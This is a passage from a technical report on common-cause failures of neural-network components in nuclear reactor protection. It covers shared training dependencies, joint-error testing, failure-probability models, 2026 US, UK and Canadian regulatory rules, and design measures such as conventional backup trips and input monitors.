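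The third task came closest to a search for shared dependencies. The researchers used GPT to compare the APR1400's main and diverse protection systems, applying a table of ways in which systems can differ from *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (Wood, Belles and colleagues, 2010). GPT reported that the systems use different technologies and manufacturers, and it noted that they share sensors, which is an important dependency. But it also answered both that different companies had designed the systems and that separate teams within the same company had designed them, and these answers are hard to reconcile.

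The researchers had given GPT a document about diversity in the APR1400, so the trial shows that the model could summarise an existing account of shared equipment, but not that it could find a dependency nobody had written down.

Shorthill and colleagues give no error rates, but they conclude that the models can support both kinds of analysis if people guide them systematically and check their output. Newer models would probably read the diagrams more accurately than GPT-4 and GPT-4o did, but that would not help if both suppliers had left Base-7 out of their documents.

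### Checking with a related model

Using a language model to look for shared dependencies can create another one. Suppose engineers at the example plant used an AI assistant to set the trip limits, and analysts check them with a review tool from a different company, but both products run on the same base model. If the assistant gave a flow limit of 80% because the base model confuses two types of fuel, the review tool is likely to confuse them too and accept the limit. The plant's records would then show agreement between two seemingly independent products.

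This check is circular because the tool that analysts trust to find shared errors tends to miss the errors it shares with the work under review. Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when they used one language model to grade others.

A small fuel-temperature network probably has little in common with a language model, so a review tool would not normally share weights with the network. They are more likely to overlap through the tools that engineers used to design the system. Engineers may have used a language model to write the input filters, draft the requirements or choose the conditions for the training data. If the base model left out very low flow when it helped choose the training data, a related review tool may leave it out of the tests.

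Analysts can reduce the problem by listing the review tool in the inventory like any other AI component. If one of the design tools uses the same base model, they should choose another review tool or have a person do that part of the review. A different base model would help, but less than it appears to, because language models from different suppliers share some errors.

A simpler rule is to let the tool add dependencies to the inventory but never remove them. Someone can check a reported dependency, such as a simulator shared by two products, against the suppliers' records, and a false alarm only wastes time. But there may be no record to confirm that two products share nothing, and accepting that result could remove the one group that matters.

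### Limits of the search

The groups multiply quickly. The example plant has 135 possible groups with one simulator and one pretrained model. With three of each, it would have

135 × 7 × 7 = 6,615

A program can discard the combinations that match no real equipment, but Shorthill and colleagues expect that experts will have to rule out the other unlikely ones. This is reasonable, but the combinations that look least likely are often those whose members seem different, and hidden sharing tends to be found among them. Analysts should therefore record why they dismissed each combination and what evidence they had beyond the members having different suppliers.

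Suppliers may also refuse to disclose their training records, because the records are valuable or a contract with another company forbids it. Analysts of conventional software have a similar problem because, as Chen and colleagues note, they cannot assess a vendor's proprietary source code. A neutral third party could examine both suppliers' records in confidence and tell the plant only where they overlap. This would work only if the suppliers had kept good records.

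Joint-error testing is the best check when the records are missing, because analysts only need to run both products. It can point to an undisclosed connection, as it did for the Google and Writer language models.

A low count of joint errors is much weaker evidence that two products are independent than a high count is that they share a dependency. If the suppliers will not say what conditions their training data covered, analysts have to guess where both networks are likely to fail.

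## How far the probability can be estimated

Joint-error tests can show that two networks fail together, but a plant's risk model needs a probability. In 2024 CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, which they believed made it hard to trust such a component with any level of integrity. Their main reason was that nobody can yet trace how an AI system's output follows from its inputs, so the causes of its failures are hard to determine.

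The US NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), a large study prepared by Idaho National Laboratory, examined whether operating records could support reliability figures for conventional digital systems, including figures for common-cause failure. It produced a plan for collecting better data but no such figures of its own. AI components have no operating record in reactor control, so they are even further from a figure based on experience. The DARE score from the EBR-II study can't provide one either, because it assesses individual estimates and not how often a network will fail when the plant needs it.

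Analysts can still calculate what the probability would be under stated assumptions. They need a component's failure rate and the fraction of its failures that it shares with the rest of its group.

### The hybrid model

Idaho National Laboratory built its hybrid model for conventional software with little or no failure history. Like the beta-factor model, it assumes that all members of a common-cause group fail together:

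shared failure probability = φ × Q

Q is the total failure probability that analysts assign to the group, and φ (phi) is the shared fraction. The remainder, (1 − φ)Q, covers failures of one component alone. So φ has the same role as β, but it comes from grades instead of failure counts.

The analysts grade seven defences from A (weakest) to E (strongest). Each grade carries a number of points, and φ is the total divided by 100,000. Shorthill and colleagues give these points in their 2024 report:

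| Defence | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input similarity | 23,976 | 4,265 | 759 | 135 | 24 |
| Understanding | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Analysis, feedback and awareness | 7,992 | 1,422 | 253 | 45 | 8 |
| Human-machine interface | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |
| Safety culture and training | 6,993 | 1,244 | 221 | 39 | 7 |
| Control | 4,995 | 888 | 158 | 28 | 5 |
| Testing | 11,988 | 2,132 | 379 | 67 | 12 |

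Suppose a group gets an A for input similarity and a C for everything else. The six C grades add up to 1,643 points, so

φ = (23,976 + 1,643) / 100,000 = 0.256

With a D for input similarity, φ falls to 0.018. If Q is 1 in 10,000, the probability of a shared failure is 1.8 in a million for this group and 26 in a million for the other. The laboratory did not build this table for AI, so the figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of how often a real network would fail.

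Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) explain in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that the model relies on grades because software has too little operating data, which most models of common-cause failure use to set their parameters. The researchers therefore adapted Humphreys's hardware checklist. They widened its range to 0.001–0.999, since redundant copies of one program should share most of their failures, and gave more weight to defences concerning diversity and human error.

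An older scheme multiplies 19 scores together. If 18 defences score 0.99, meaning almost no protection, and the last scores 0.1, the product is only 0.083, which makes the system look well protected despite 18 weak defences. Adding points instead avoids this problem. That is a sensible choice, but the points still come from engineers' judgement.

The 2022 version also graded redundancy and diversity. The 2024 table has no row for them, which probably explains why seven A grades now give a maximum β of 0.759 instead of 0.999. This maximum is too low for the errors of four identical networks, which have a β close to 1.

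### How much rests on the grades

Moving one defence up by one grade cuts its points by a factor of about 5.6. The next table keeps Q at 1 in 10,000 and changes only the grades:

| Input similarity | Other six defences | φ | Shared failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All A | 0.759 | 76 |
| A | All C | 0.256 | 26 |
| A | All E | 0.240 | 24 |
| B | All C | 0.059 | 5.9 |
| C | All C | 0.024 | 2.4 |
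| D | All C | 0.018 | 1.8 |
| E | All E | 0.00076 | 0.08 |

The result changes by a factor of about 1,000 across the full range of grades. More worryingly, a disagreement over whether to grade input similarity A or B is enough to change it by a factor of more than four.

Analysts could easily disagree in this way about the example plant. Each division has its own flow meter, which suggests a good grade for input similarity. But the four meters measure the same coolant and agree to within 1%, which suggests a bad grade. The bad grade is right for a network that is wrong over a wide range of flows, but an analyst thinking about faulty meters could reasonably choose the good one.

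The table also has no row for a shared pretrained model or shared training data. FuelSense and CoreTemp, the example plant's main and backup networks, use separate flow meters, so they might get a D for input similarity and average grades elsewhere, which would make φ 0.018. In the invented joint-error test, however, CoreTemp missed 60% of the transients that FuelSense missed. The test deliberately used hard cases, so 60% is not the right value for φ either, but a method that can give about 2% for two networks with a common origin leaves out the most important fact about them.

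The 2022 version multiplies each group's factor by the component's whole failure probability, which causes a further problem when a component belongs to several groups. A copy of FuelSense belongs to four, one each for its weights, Base-7, Simulator S and the flow meters. If each group had a factor of 0.256, the factors would add up to 1.02, and the network's shared failures would have a higher total probability than all its failures. Shorthill and colleagues suggest scaling the factors down until they add up to 1. The 2024 version gives each group its own Q, but then someone has to decide how much of the network's failure probability belongs to each.

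### The total failure probability

None of this helps unless the analysts know Q. For conventional software, they often take a bound from IEC 61508, whose strictest level requires a safety function to fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. But that bound is a target, and software can meet the standard's development requirements without anyone having measured how often it fails.

Shorthill and colleagues want to replace the bound with an estimate based on defects. Their ORCAS method sorts bug reports into five classes (algorithm, assignment, checking, function and timing) and calculates how often each class leads to each type of unsafe control action. In the reports they sorted by hand, for example, 62% of timing defects led to a command at the wrong time. The method then multiplies each fraction by the probability that a defect of that class remains after development, and adds up the results.

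To save labour, the researchers also used a language-processing tool to sort the reports. Its sorting matched a researcher's on 63 of the 86 reports from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. That is useful but not very precise, and the researchers could not always agree with each other on the type of unsafe action.

The method seems hard to extend to a trained network. A gap in the training data fits none of the five classes, and nobody reports it until the network has failed. ORCAS could cover the conventional code around the network, such as the input filters, but Q for the network itself would remain unknown.

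### What failure-free tests can support

Testing offers another way to estimate Q that does not depend on knowing how the network works. Suppose a network meets n independent demands, representative of those it will face in service, and never fails. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

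Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the probability were higher, a record with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 demands.

Real demands are far too rare to estimate the probability from. US plants had about 340 unexpected reactor trips from 2016 to 2023, according to the NRC report. At that rate, the whole US fleet would take about 700 years to produce 30,000 demands, even if every plant used the same network and every trip tested it.

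Demands are also easy to overcount. Four copies that receive the same transient count as one demand, since they would pass or fail together. Successive estimates within a transient are not independent either. Each EBR-II test set contained 510,000 estimates but only 255 transients, so even a perfect score would have supported an upper bound on the failure probability of no better than 3/255, or about 1.2% per transient. Retraining the network resets the count to zero.

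Simulators make the required number of tests manageable. If each transient lasts 200 seconds and the simulator runs at the speed of a real plant, one computer can simulate 30,000 transients in about ten weeks. The difficulty is ensuring that those transients are representative.

Suppose that 1% of the real demands on the example plant's network involve flow below 60%, and that the network always fails on them. Its developers never simulated such low flow, and the testers use the same set of conditions. All 30,000 runs succeed. The true failure probability is

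(0.99 × p for familiar demands) + (0.01 × 1)

which is at least 1 in 100, or a hundred times the bound that the tests seem to support. Another million runs would not help, because none of them would enter the region where the network fails. To claim 1 in 10,000 overall, the testers would need to show that fewer than 1 real demand in 10,000 falls outside the conditions they simulated. That is a claim about how accidents happen, and the simulator cannot supply it.

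Even runs that cover low flow are not representative if the network has learned the simulator's bias, because wrong estimates then pass the test.

The bound is therefore valid, but only for the kind of demand that the tests contain. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC make a different argument against testing, that an AI system has far too many internal states to cover. A statistical test does not need to cover every state, but like an opinion poll, it fails if its sample systematically leaves some out.

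### What US operating records contain

If tests cannot establish the probability for AI, experience with conventional digital systems may at least suggest a reasonable range. The NRC report searched the event reports that plants must send to the regulator and the industry's own database, which also covers minor problems. It also summarises two earlier studies, by Brookhaven National Laboratory and EPRI.

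| Study | Period | Digital events | Common-cause findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC report, regulatory event reports | 2016–2023 | 43 of 1,580 | No count |
| NRC report, industry database | 1997–2023 | 636 possible events | No count |
| Brookhaven | 2005–2016 | 97 | 18 potential or confirmed failures |
| EPRI | 1987–2006 | 322 examined in detail | 104 events with defects common to redundant equipment |

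Of the 43 events, 23 involved hardware and 20 software. Errors in design and modelling caused 45% of the software events, wrong logic settings caused 25%, and wrong configurations or setpoints caused another 25%. Digital faults accounted for 19 of the roughly 340 unexpected trips.

The industry database has far more events, but 61% of its software failures and 89% of its hardware failures have no known cause, so analysts can't tell whether any two of those failures had a common cause. More than half of the database's 636 events involved radiation monitors or plant process computers, which risk models generally leave out.

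The database also does not record how often digital components had to work or how long they ran, which matters even more for estimating a probability. It has no device identifiers for software either. An analyst can therefore count some of the failures but cannot calculate a failure rate. For example, digital events rose from 1.4% of the regulatory reports in 2016 to 5.6% in 2023. This could mean that digital equipment became less reliable, plants installed more of it, or other kinds of event became rarer. The total number of reports did fall by more than half.

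Dividing Brookhaven's 18 by its 97 does not give a sound estimate of β (it would be 0.19). Some of the 18 were only potential common-cause failures, and they include hardware and maintenance problems, such as an incorrect torque value that stopped containment isolation valves from closing at Oconee. Plants report events because they were serious or broke a rule, so the reports are not a representative sample of digital failures.

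EPRI's figures are hard to convert for a different reason. EPRI found common defects in 27 of 49 events in safety systems and 77 of 273 events elsewhere. The share is higher in safety systems, perhaps because they contain more duplicate equipment that can have the same defect. But EPRI found no case in which a common defect had disabled a whole safety system. The only potential case linked to software was a flaw in an automatic self-test, which closely matches the one at Turkey Point.

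Some software is left out of the count. The NRC report describes a European review in which a plant discovered, years after installing the relays that controlled its emergency diesel generators, that the relays contained software. Until then, nobody would have looked for a software failure in them.

### The dispute over conservative assumptions

Analysts who lack data still have to enter a value in the risk model, and they disagree about which one to use. One side wants realistic values and thinks cautious ones make conventional digital systems look worse than they are. Shorthill and colleagues call the usual bounds from IEC 61508 overly conservative. In 2024, EPRI proposed a general factor of 0.05, based on data pooled from several sources.

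The evidence for this side starts with EPRI's older review, which found no actual system-wide failure in safety equipment. EPRI also argued that event records are skewed because they include failures but not successes. For example, the records include failures of digital feedwater controls, although anecdotal evidence suggests that these controls have made plants much more reliable.

A further complaint is that a cautious assumption can dominate the whole result. The NRC report reproduces a 1998 calculation for a digital system that starts emergency cooling:

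| Assumed β | Calculated chance that the system is unavailable |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 in a million |
| 0.1 | 19 in a million |
| 0.2 | 42 in a million |

The estimated probability rises almost in proportion to a number that the analysts assumed. If they set that number too high, the plant may spend money on a second digital system when its real weakness is a pump.

Others reply that a shortage of data does not justify a low estimate. Many engineers hold that nobody can quantify the probability of a design error, and that generic data is inappropriate because each error is specific to a design. Nordic researchers usually assume complete dependence, a β of 1, between identical software modules. They accept that this may be too high when the modules differ, but say the data cannot yet support a specific lower value. The NRC report expresses similar caution about an Idaho study that used a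 hypothetical range for β, and says that licensing needs empirical data.

EPRI's clean record is reassuring, but this side can also fairly reply that nobody can say how reassuring without knowing how many times the safety systems had to act. They seldom have to, and EPRI acknowledged a shortage of data on how often they did. By the 3/n rule, no shared failures in 300 demands would support an upper bound of only 1 in 100 per demand.

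Part of the disagreement arises because the two factors are fractions of different sets of failures. EPRI's 0.05 applies to failures of digital components in general, many of which are hardware faults in one channel, while the Nordic value of 1 applies to errors in identical software. Both could be right about the same equipment. If 5% of a channel's failures came from software and were all shared, and the other 95% came from hardware and were never shared, the overall factor would be 0.05.

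This makes EPRI's factor a poor choice for AI. If half of a channel's failures came from errors in its network, as in the earlier calculation for the example plant, the overall factor would exceed 0.5. EPRI also requires a plant to justify that it has properly addressed design errors, and then to model every dependency it has identified, before applying 0.05 to what remains. The regulators doubt that existing verification methods can meet the first requirement for an AI component. The second would not cover a pretrained model that neither supplier disclosed, because the plant would not have identified it.

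The cautious side has the stronger case for identical copies of a network, because the way the copies work implies a β near 1, even without failure data. Its case is weaker for networks that really differ. Assuming that two such networks always fail together would give a plant no credit for the second one, although the experiments with separately written programs suggest that it would help. A joint-error test could justify some credit, at least for the conditions it covers.

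In an international exercise called DIGMAP, organised through the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, teams from several countries modelled the same fictional digital protection system. Such comparisons can show how much the estimate depends on the modeller's choices, but not which value for shared software failure is right, because a fictional system has no failures to count.

A plant that relies less on the network may not need a precise estimate of its failure probability. Suppose the example plant can accept one missed trip in 100,000 demands. If it relied on the network alone, its engineers would need about 300,000 representative demands without a failure to support that figure. If it also had a conventional low-flow trip that failed once in 1,000 demands, independently of the network, the network could fail as often as once in 100 demands. About 300 failure-free, representative demands would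 then be enough. These would still have to include the conditions missing from the training data, and the engineers would have to justify the assumption of independence with something other than the test results.

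## Design measures and the regulatory tests they must pass

Regulators of conventional digital systems have long lacked a reliable probability of common-cause failure, so they ask designers to assume that redundant channels fail together and to show that the plant would remain safe. This approach suits AI components, whose failure probability is also unknown, but it works only if the designers know which parts could fail together.

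### The US position

General Design Criterion 22 is one of the basic US reactor requirements dating from 1971. It requires a design in which redundant channels keep their protective function through natural disasters, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents, unless the applicant can justify the design in some other way. Designers must use, "to the extent practical", techniques such as functional diversity, which means detecting or handling the same event in different ways. The criterion does not mention software, so it applies equally to neural networks and relays.

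In May 2023 the commissioners who head the NRC decided how applicants must deal with common-cause failure in digital systems, after their staff proposed changes in a paper numbered SECY-22-0076. The NRC reproduces the decision's four points in Branch Technical Position 7-19. An applicant must:

- assess the defence in depth and diversity of the whole facility, in as much detail as the system's importance to risk warrants
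- analyse each assumed common-cause failure with realistic calculations, a risk-informed approach, or both
- show that the failure can reasonably be prevented or mitigated or adds little risk, and otherwise provide a diverse way to do the job
- provide control-room displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause, or offer an equally safe alternative

The main change was wider use of risk arguments. The staff had asked that this include the option of omitting a diverse automatic system. The policy applies to all licensing routes.

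Revision 9 of the Branch Technical Position, from May 2024, is the staff's guide to reviewing these assessments. It lists three signs that redundant divisions may be vulnerable, and the example plant has all of them:

- identical requirements or designs, such as main and backup trips that both act on an estimated fuel temperature
- identical copies of software, such as the four copies of FuelSense
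- unidentified dependencies, unintended interactions or emergent behaviour, such as the reliance of both networks on Base-7 and Simulator S

The NRC treats digital common-cause failures as beyond the design basis, meaning they are possible but designers judged them too unlikely to cover fully. Applicants still have to analyse them, but may use realistic rather than pessimistic assumptions about power levels, temperatures and which equipment works. They also don't have to analyse two accidents occurring together. NRC staff reason that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but other methods, such as realistic calculations, can address their effects.

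Common-cause failure may not be "too unlikely" when the shared component is a learned model. If every copy of FuelSense fails when flow drops below 60%, the common-cause failure will happen as often as flow drops that low. A plant that expects one such drop in its lifetime should therefore expect one common-cause failure.

### Changes under way in 2026

The criterion, the 2023 decision and the 2024 guidance all appear to have been in force in early October 2026. However, in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale (Executive Order 14300), and some of the resulting proposals could make the criterion less binding.

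The most important is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026. It would let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption. Its summary announces new wording for Criterion 28, on control-rod accidents, but not for Criterion 22. So the diversity requirement might stay on the books while becoming easier to depart from. Two other provisions could matter for AI:

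- The NRC would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events, with draft guidance that sorts events by "data-backed" thresholds. There are no such data for shared errors in AI components.
- Plants could use calculated risk to show that a modification does not raise the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions by more than a minimal amount. A retrained network would be a modification, and nobody can yet calculate its failure probability.

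NRC chairman Ho Nieh described the aim of the proposed licensing overhaul as "optionality", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. More options leave more to the judgement of individual reviewers, and the agency is losing experienced ones. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes commissioner Bradley Crowell, who complained in May that "interns and fellows" would replace the senior people who had left.

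The final rule is due on 26 February 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). That date could slip, since in March the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* had listed the proposed rule for April.

A separate rule would slightly strengthen the written requirement. The 1991 edition of IEEE 603, the safety-system standard that US regulations currently reference, has no clause on common-cause failure. In *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025), the NRC proposed to adopt the 2018 edition, which has one. The clause's first sentence, which would be binding, requires designers to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat a safety function. The NRC would treat the rest as guidance, partly because the clause leaves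 out the risk-informed options that the commissioners approved in 2023. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance gives 30 October 2026 as the planned date for this rule.

Part 53, a new voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors, became final in March 2026. It makes probabilistic risk assessment central, whereas the older routes use it mainly as a supplement (Campbell 2026, in *Navigating Nuclear*). The 2023 policy should still apply, because the commissioners did not tie it to a licensing route. But an applicant with an AI component would rely more heavily on a calculation that lacks a crucial number.

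### Ways to satisfy the reviewers

An applicant can remove the vulnerability, provide another means of protection, show that the consequences are tolerable, or make a risk-informed case. The table lists the NRC's tests for each option, with a judgement of how well four copies of FuelSense would meet them.

| Route | What the applicant has to show | Prospects for FuelSense |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the vulnerability through diversity | Each diverse part can perform the function alone, and the parts share no resource or engineering tool that could defeat both | None, because the copies are identical |
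| Remove it through testing | The system gives the right output for every combination and sequence of inputs | Poor |
| Provide another means | An existing system, a new system or the operators can do the same job or a different one that suffices, and are unlikely to fail from the same cause | Good, with a conventional trip |
| Show tolerable consequences | Releases stay within 10% of the dose guidelines for expected disturbances and within the full guidelines for accidents, and the relevant barriers hold | Depends on what the reactor does without a trip |
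| Make a risk-informed case | The failure adds less than 1 in a million a year to the chance of core damage, and less than 1 in 10 million to that of a large early release | Poor without a conventional trip |

Applicants can also propose other ways to remove a vulnerability, such as the NRC's example of a watchdog timer, a separate device that puts equipment into a safe state if the software stops responding. The timer would help if all four networks crashed, but not if they kept running and output 1,350°C. For less important systems, a qualitative argument about design quality and operating experience can be enough.

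The backup means of protection does not have to be safety-grade equipment, as long as it is good enough to work in the event it is meant to handle, so many plants can afford this option.

The risk-informed route can avoid the missing probability, because applicants may assume that the common-cause failure is certain. Suppose the example plant loses coolant flow once in ten years, FuelSense always misses it, and every missed trip damages the core. If a conventional trip fails once in 1,000 demands, the added risk is

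0.1 × 1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10,000 a year

which is a hundred times the limit for a failure that counts as adding little risk. To get down to the limit, the applicant would have to justify a failure probability of 1 in 100 for FuelSense. But exceeding the limit doesn't rule out the design. The same conventional trip could still satisfy the reviewers as another means of protection.

The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* contains the staff's replies to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group that objected to several parts of the draft guidance. The institute wanted the guidance to cover only the most important digital safety systems. The staff refused, which matters for AI because a control system that is not safety equipment can still create the need for a trip. The institute also called it excessive to require a "correct and complete" hazard analysis from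 applicants who propose an alternative to diversity. The staff replied that diversity is necessary because nobody can ensure that a design is free of common-cause failure, so an applicant who wants less diversity must justify confidence in the design. The final guidance uses the wording "sufficiently correct and complete," but even an analysis meeting that standard would be hard to produce for a network with undisclosed training data.

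### Britain, Canada and IEC 62340

Under the Safety Assessment Principles of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, a designer should generally not claim that common-cause failure defeats a system less than once in 100,000 demands. For a complex or novel system, the designer may have to assume a higher failure rate. Adding redundant copies of FuelSense could not get around this limit. The principles also favour detecting a fault through different variables. For software, British regulators look for evidence of a sound development process and for independent checks of the finished product.

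Canada requires two separate, independent and diverse means of shutting down a reactor. In its CANDU reactors, one system drops rods into the core and the other injects a liquid that absorbs neutrons. The US criteria also require two ways to control the chain reaction, but the second only has to handle planned, normal changes in power. The Canadian arrangement gives stronger protection if a shutdown mechanism fails, but it would not help against a shared AI error if both systems relied on the same estimate of fuel temperature.

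IEC 62340, an international standard from 2007, deals specifically with common-cause failure in the control equipment that performs a plant's most important safety functions. It requires independent systems as well as good development practice, so that the plant can survive a common-cause failure. It also stresses that designers need a complete and precise specification of each safety function, based on an analysis of the accidents the plant must withstand. AI fits this requirement badly because, although engineers can specify that the reactor must trip above 1,400°C, a neural network learns its behaviour from examples.

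### Where the rules fit a learned model badly

The NRC's testing route shows the mismatch most clearly. Suppose each of FuelSense's three readings can take 4,096 values, a common resolution for a digitised signal. That allows

4,096³ ≈ 69 billion

combinations. A computer that checked a million a second would finish in about 19 hours. The order of the readings would not matter to a network that uses only current values, so a small frozen network could, perhaps surprisingly, complete the mechanical part of the test. (A network that used the last ten values of each reading would have about 10¹⁰⁸ combinations.)

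FuelSense is hard to test because engineers cannot work out every correct output from a written rule, as they can for a voting circuit. The correct fuel temperatures would have to come from a simulator, and even 69 billion checks would not reveal that simulator's bias.

The rules on diversity are also hard to apply. Under the guidance, different technologies, algorithms or logic count as forms of diversity, so two networks with different architectures could qualify even if both learned from Simulator S. The closest rule to this case is that diverse parts must not share an engineering tool that could defeat both. A strict reviewer could count the simulator and the AI assistant that helped set the trip limits as such tools, although the guidance mentions neither.

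A reviewer may also assume that equipment diverse from the failed system works as designed. The design of conventional logic is a written rule, but nobody can say exactly what "as designed" means for CoreTemp when flow is below 60%.

The testing route requires the installed system to perform the same functions as the one the engineers tested, so they would have to repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

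The Canadian, British and American regulators' 2024 paper on AI advises designers to keep AI systems simple, put boundaries around them and build them from modules. A simple network has fewer inputs to test, as the calculation above shows. A boundary limits the damage from errors that the tests miss, for example by restricting the conditions in which the AI may act or the commands it may give. Modular design lets engineers test or replace one small model without disturbing the others. But modules can share training data, so a modular system still needs protection that doesn't depend on any of the modules.

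### A conventional trip that bypasses the AI

The example plant could add a reactor trip that activates when the coolant pumps slow to 75% of normal speed. The trip would have its own sensors and simple logic, and its signal would go directly to the breakers that release the control rods. FuelSense could still trip the reactor, but it could not block this trip.

If two pumps lose power, their speed falls about as fast as the flow, so the new trip would act after about 12 seconds, like the low-flow trip considered earlier. The new trip protects against missing training data, simulator bias, a bad update and tampering with the network, because none of these can affect it.

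It cannot protect against an event that leaves pump speed unchanged, and such gaps can matter more than the trip's own reliability. Suppose network errors and other shared faults defeat the main trip on 5 demands in 10,000, as in the earlier calculation. The conventional trip responds to 95% of events and fails once in 1,000 of them. If its gaps are unrelated to the network's errors, no trip occurs with probability

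0.0005 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

or 2.5 in 100,000, about a twentieth of the original figure. Making the conventional trip perfectly reliable would barely change this. Extending it to 99% of events would cut the figure to about 5.5 in a million.

The trip limit is a second weakness. Engineers should derive at least the backup's limits without the AI assistant, so that its mistakes don't affect the backup.

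### Manual actuation from independent indications

Operators need the raw-signal displays described earlier to back up the automatic systems, and these should show pump speed as well as coolant temperature and neutron flux. The manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that might fail, as the NRC recommends. A button that could trip the reactor only by sending a signal through FuelSense's computer would be of little use if that computer had crashed.

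This removes the dependence that made the operators miss nearly every trip the network missed. It does not cover events that are too fast for people to handle. The NRC accepts manual action only if a human-factors evaluation shows that operators can do it reliably in the time available. In the loss of flow, the reactor needs to trip after 27 seconds, which is too soon to count on anyone noticing a conflict between displays and deciding which to believe. Emergency cooling is a better candidate for manual action if the fuel can withstand a delay of a few minutes. Even with working instruments, crews in the Turkey Point simulator exercises needed up to 3 minutes 15 seconds.

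False reports of success are another danger. The NRC warns that if the display shows that everything started, operators may take longer to sort out a partial start of emergency cooling than a complete failure. The independent displays should therefore show measured cooling flow, not just the command to start.

### Conventional limits on AI outputs

A conventional limit can stop the control system from causing an accident. In the earlier example, FuelSense read 300°C too low, so power control raised the true fuel temperature from 1,200°C to 1,500°C. Suppose the coolant is at 300°C and the temperature difference between fuel and coolant is proportional to power. That difference is 900°C at full power, so the fuel would reach 1,500°C at 133% power.

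A simple circuit that stops the control rods from withdrawing when neutron flux reaches 105% would hold the fuel at about

300 + (1.05 × 900) = 1,245°C

however wrong the estimate was. The circuit needs no knowledge of how the network works, so retraining the network would not affect it.

The limit cannot correct errors within the permitted range, and it does not shut the reactor down. In a loss of flow, the fuel can overheat without any increase in power, so the circuit would do nothing. It also depends on a correct flux reading. If the same faulty flux sensor supplied both FuelSense and the limit, the control system could exceed 105% without triggering the circuit.

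### Different sensors or physical principles

The best backup signal depends on the event. The next table shows in simplified form how four signals would respond in the example plant.

| Event | Pump speed | Coolant flow | Neutron flux | Coolant temperature leaving the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps lose power | Falls quickly | Falls quickly | Changes little at first | Rises after a delay |
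| A pipe is partly blocked | May change little | Falls | Changes little at first | Rises after a delay |
| Power control raises power | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises quickly | Rises after a delay |

No single signal gives early warning of all three events. Pump speed and flux cover two of them well, and the thermometer provides a slower check on the third. A separate flow meter would detect a blocked pipe faster, but it could share a calibration error with the meters that supply the network.

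This approach protects against a faulty shared sensor and many of the network's errors. It is weaker against accidents that barely change any of the chosen signals and against mistakes in the accident analysis, since engineers who misunderstand an event may choose the wrong signals for it.

### Separate models for separate functions

Criterion 24 of the US design criteria restricts connections between the control and protection systems. A shared model undermines this separation even if no cable joins the two systems, because one error in the model can both raise the reactor's power and keep the protection system from detecting the rise. The example plant could therefore use one model for power control and another for the reactor trip and emergency cooling.

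If the control network alone reads 300°C too low, the protection network can still trip the reactor as the fuel passes 1,400°C. Separate models also let engineers train the control network to be accurate near normal power and the protection network to be accurate in accidents.

Using FuelSense for control and CoreTemp for protection would provide much less independence than it appears to, because both models come from Base-7 and Simulator S. Experiments with other kinds of software suggest that even separately developed models will share some errors. Separate models are probably best used to keep a control error from becoming a protection failure, not to replace a conventional trip.

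Their estimates will also sometimes differ. Operators would need to know which estimate the reactor's controls are using, or they could mistake a harmless difference for a fault.

### A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs

Adelard's report for the British regulator considers monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs, and advises against relying heavily on them. With such a monitor, each division of the example plant would have a network that estimates the fuel temperature, a monitor that checks whether the current readings resemble the training data, and a switch that uses the estimate only if the monitor accepts the readings. Otherwise the division would fall back on a conventional limit for the temperature of the coolant leaving the core.

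The fallback is essential. In the EBR-II study, the reliability score rejected about a quarter of all estimates even in familiar conditions. If each rejection counted as a vote to trip, the reactor would hardly ever run, because four copies with nearly the same readings would usually reject their estimates together. Holding the last accepted estimate would be worse, because the display and the trip logic would keep using a normal temperature throughout the accident.

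A good monitor would catch the loss of flow when flow fell below 60%, and the restart with unusually cold coolant. But a monitor built from the same data as the network can share its defects in several ways:

- If Simulator S exaggerates cooling, the readings and the wrong estimate both match the training data, so the monitor has no reason to object.
- If the monitor is itself a neural network, its judgement of an unfamiliar input can be as unreliable as the estimate it is checking.
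- If the developers tune the monitor on the same transients as the network, they may set it to accept conditions where the network fails but their test set contains no failures.
- If one input filter serves both, and it replaces a real fall in flow with the last normal value, both see a familiar reading.

Part of the monitor can use fixed rules instead of machine learning. The developers know that the transients in their data never went below 60% flow, so they can write a rule that rejects the estimate whenever flow is below that level. Such a rule would still miss simulator bias and rare combinations of ordinary readings like those in the EBR-II study.

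### The example plant before and after

Suppose the plant now has conventional trips on low pump speed and high flux, manual controls with independent displays, a 105% power limit, and a monitor that uses written ranges. People derived the conventional limits without the AI assistant. Protection still uses FuelSense, with CoreTemp as the backup. The table assumes that both networks have the same errors.

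| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps lose power | No automatic trip, and the fuel passes 1,500°C | Trip after about 12 seconds, with the fuel near 1,280°C |
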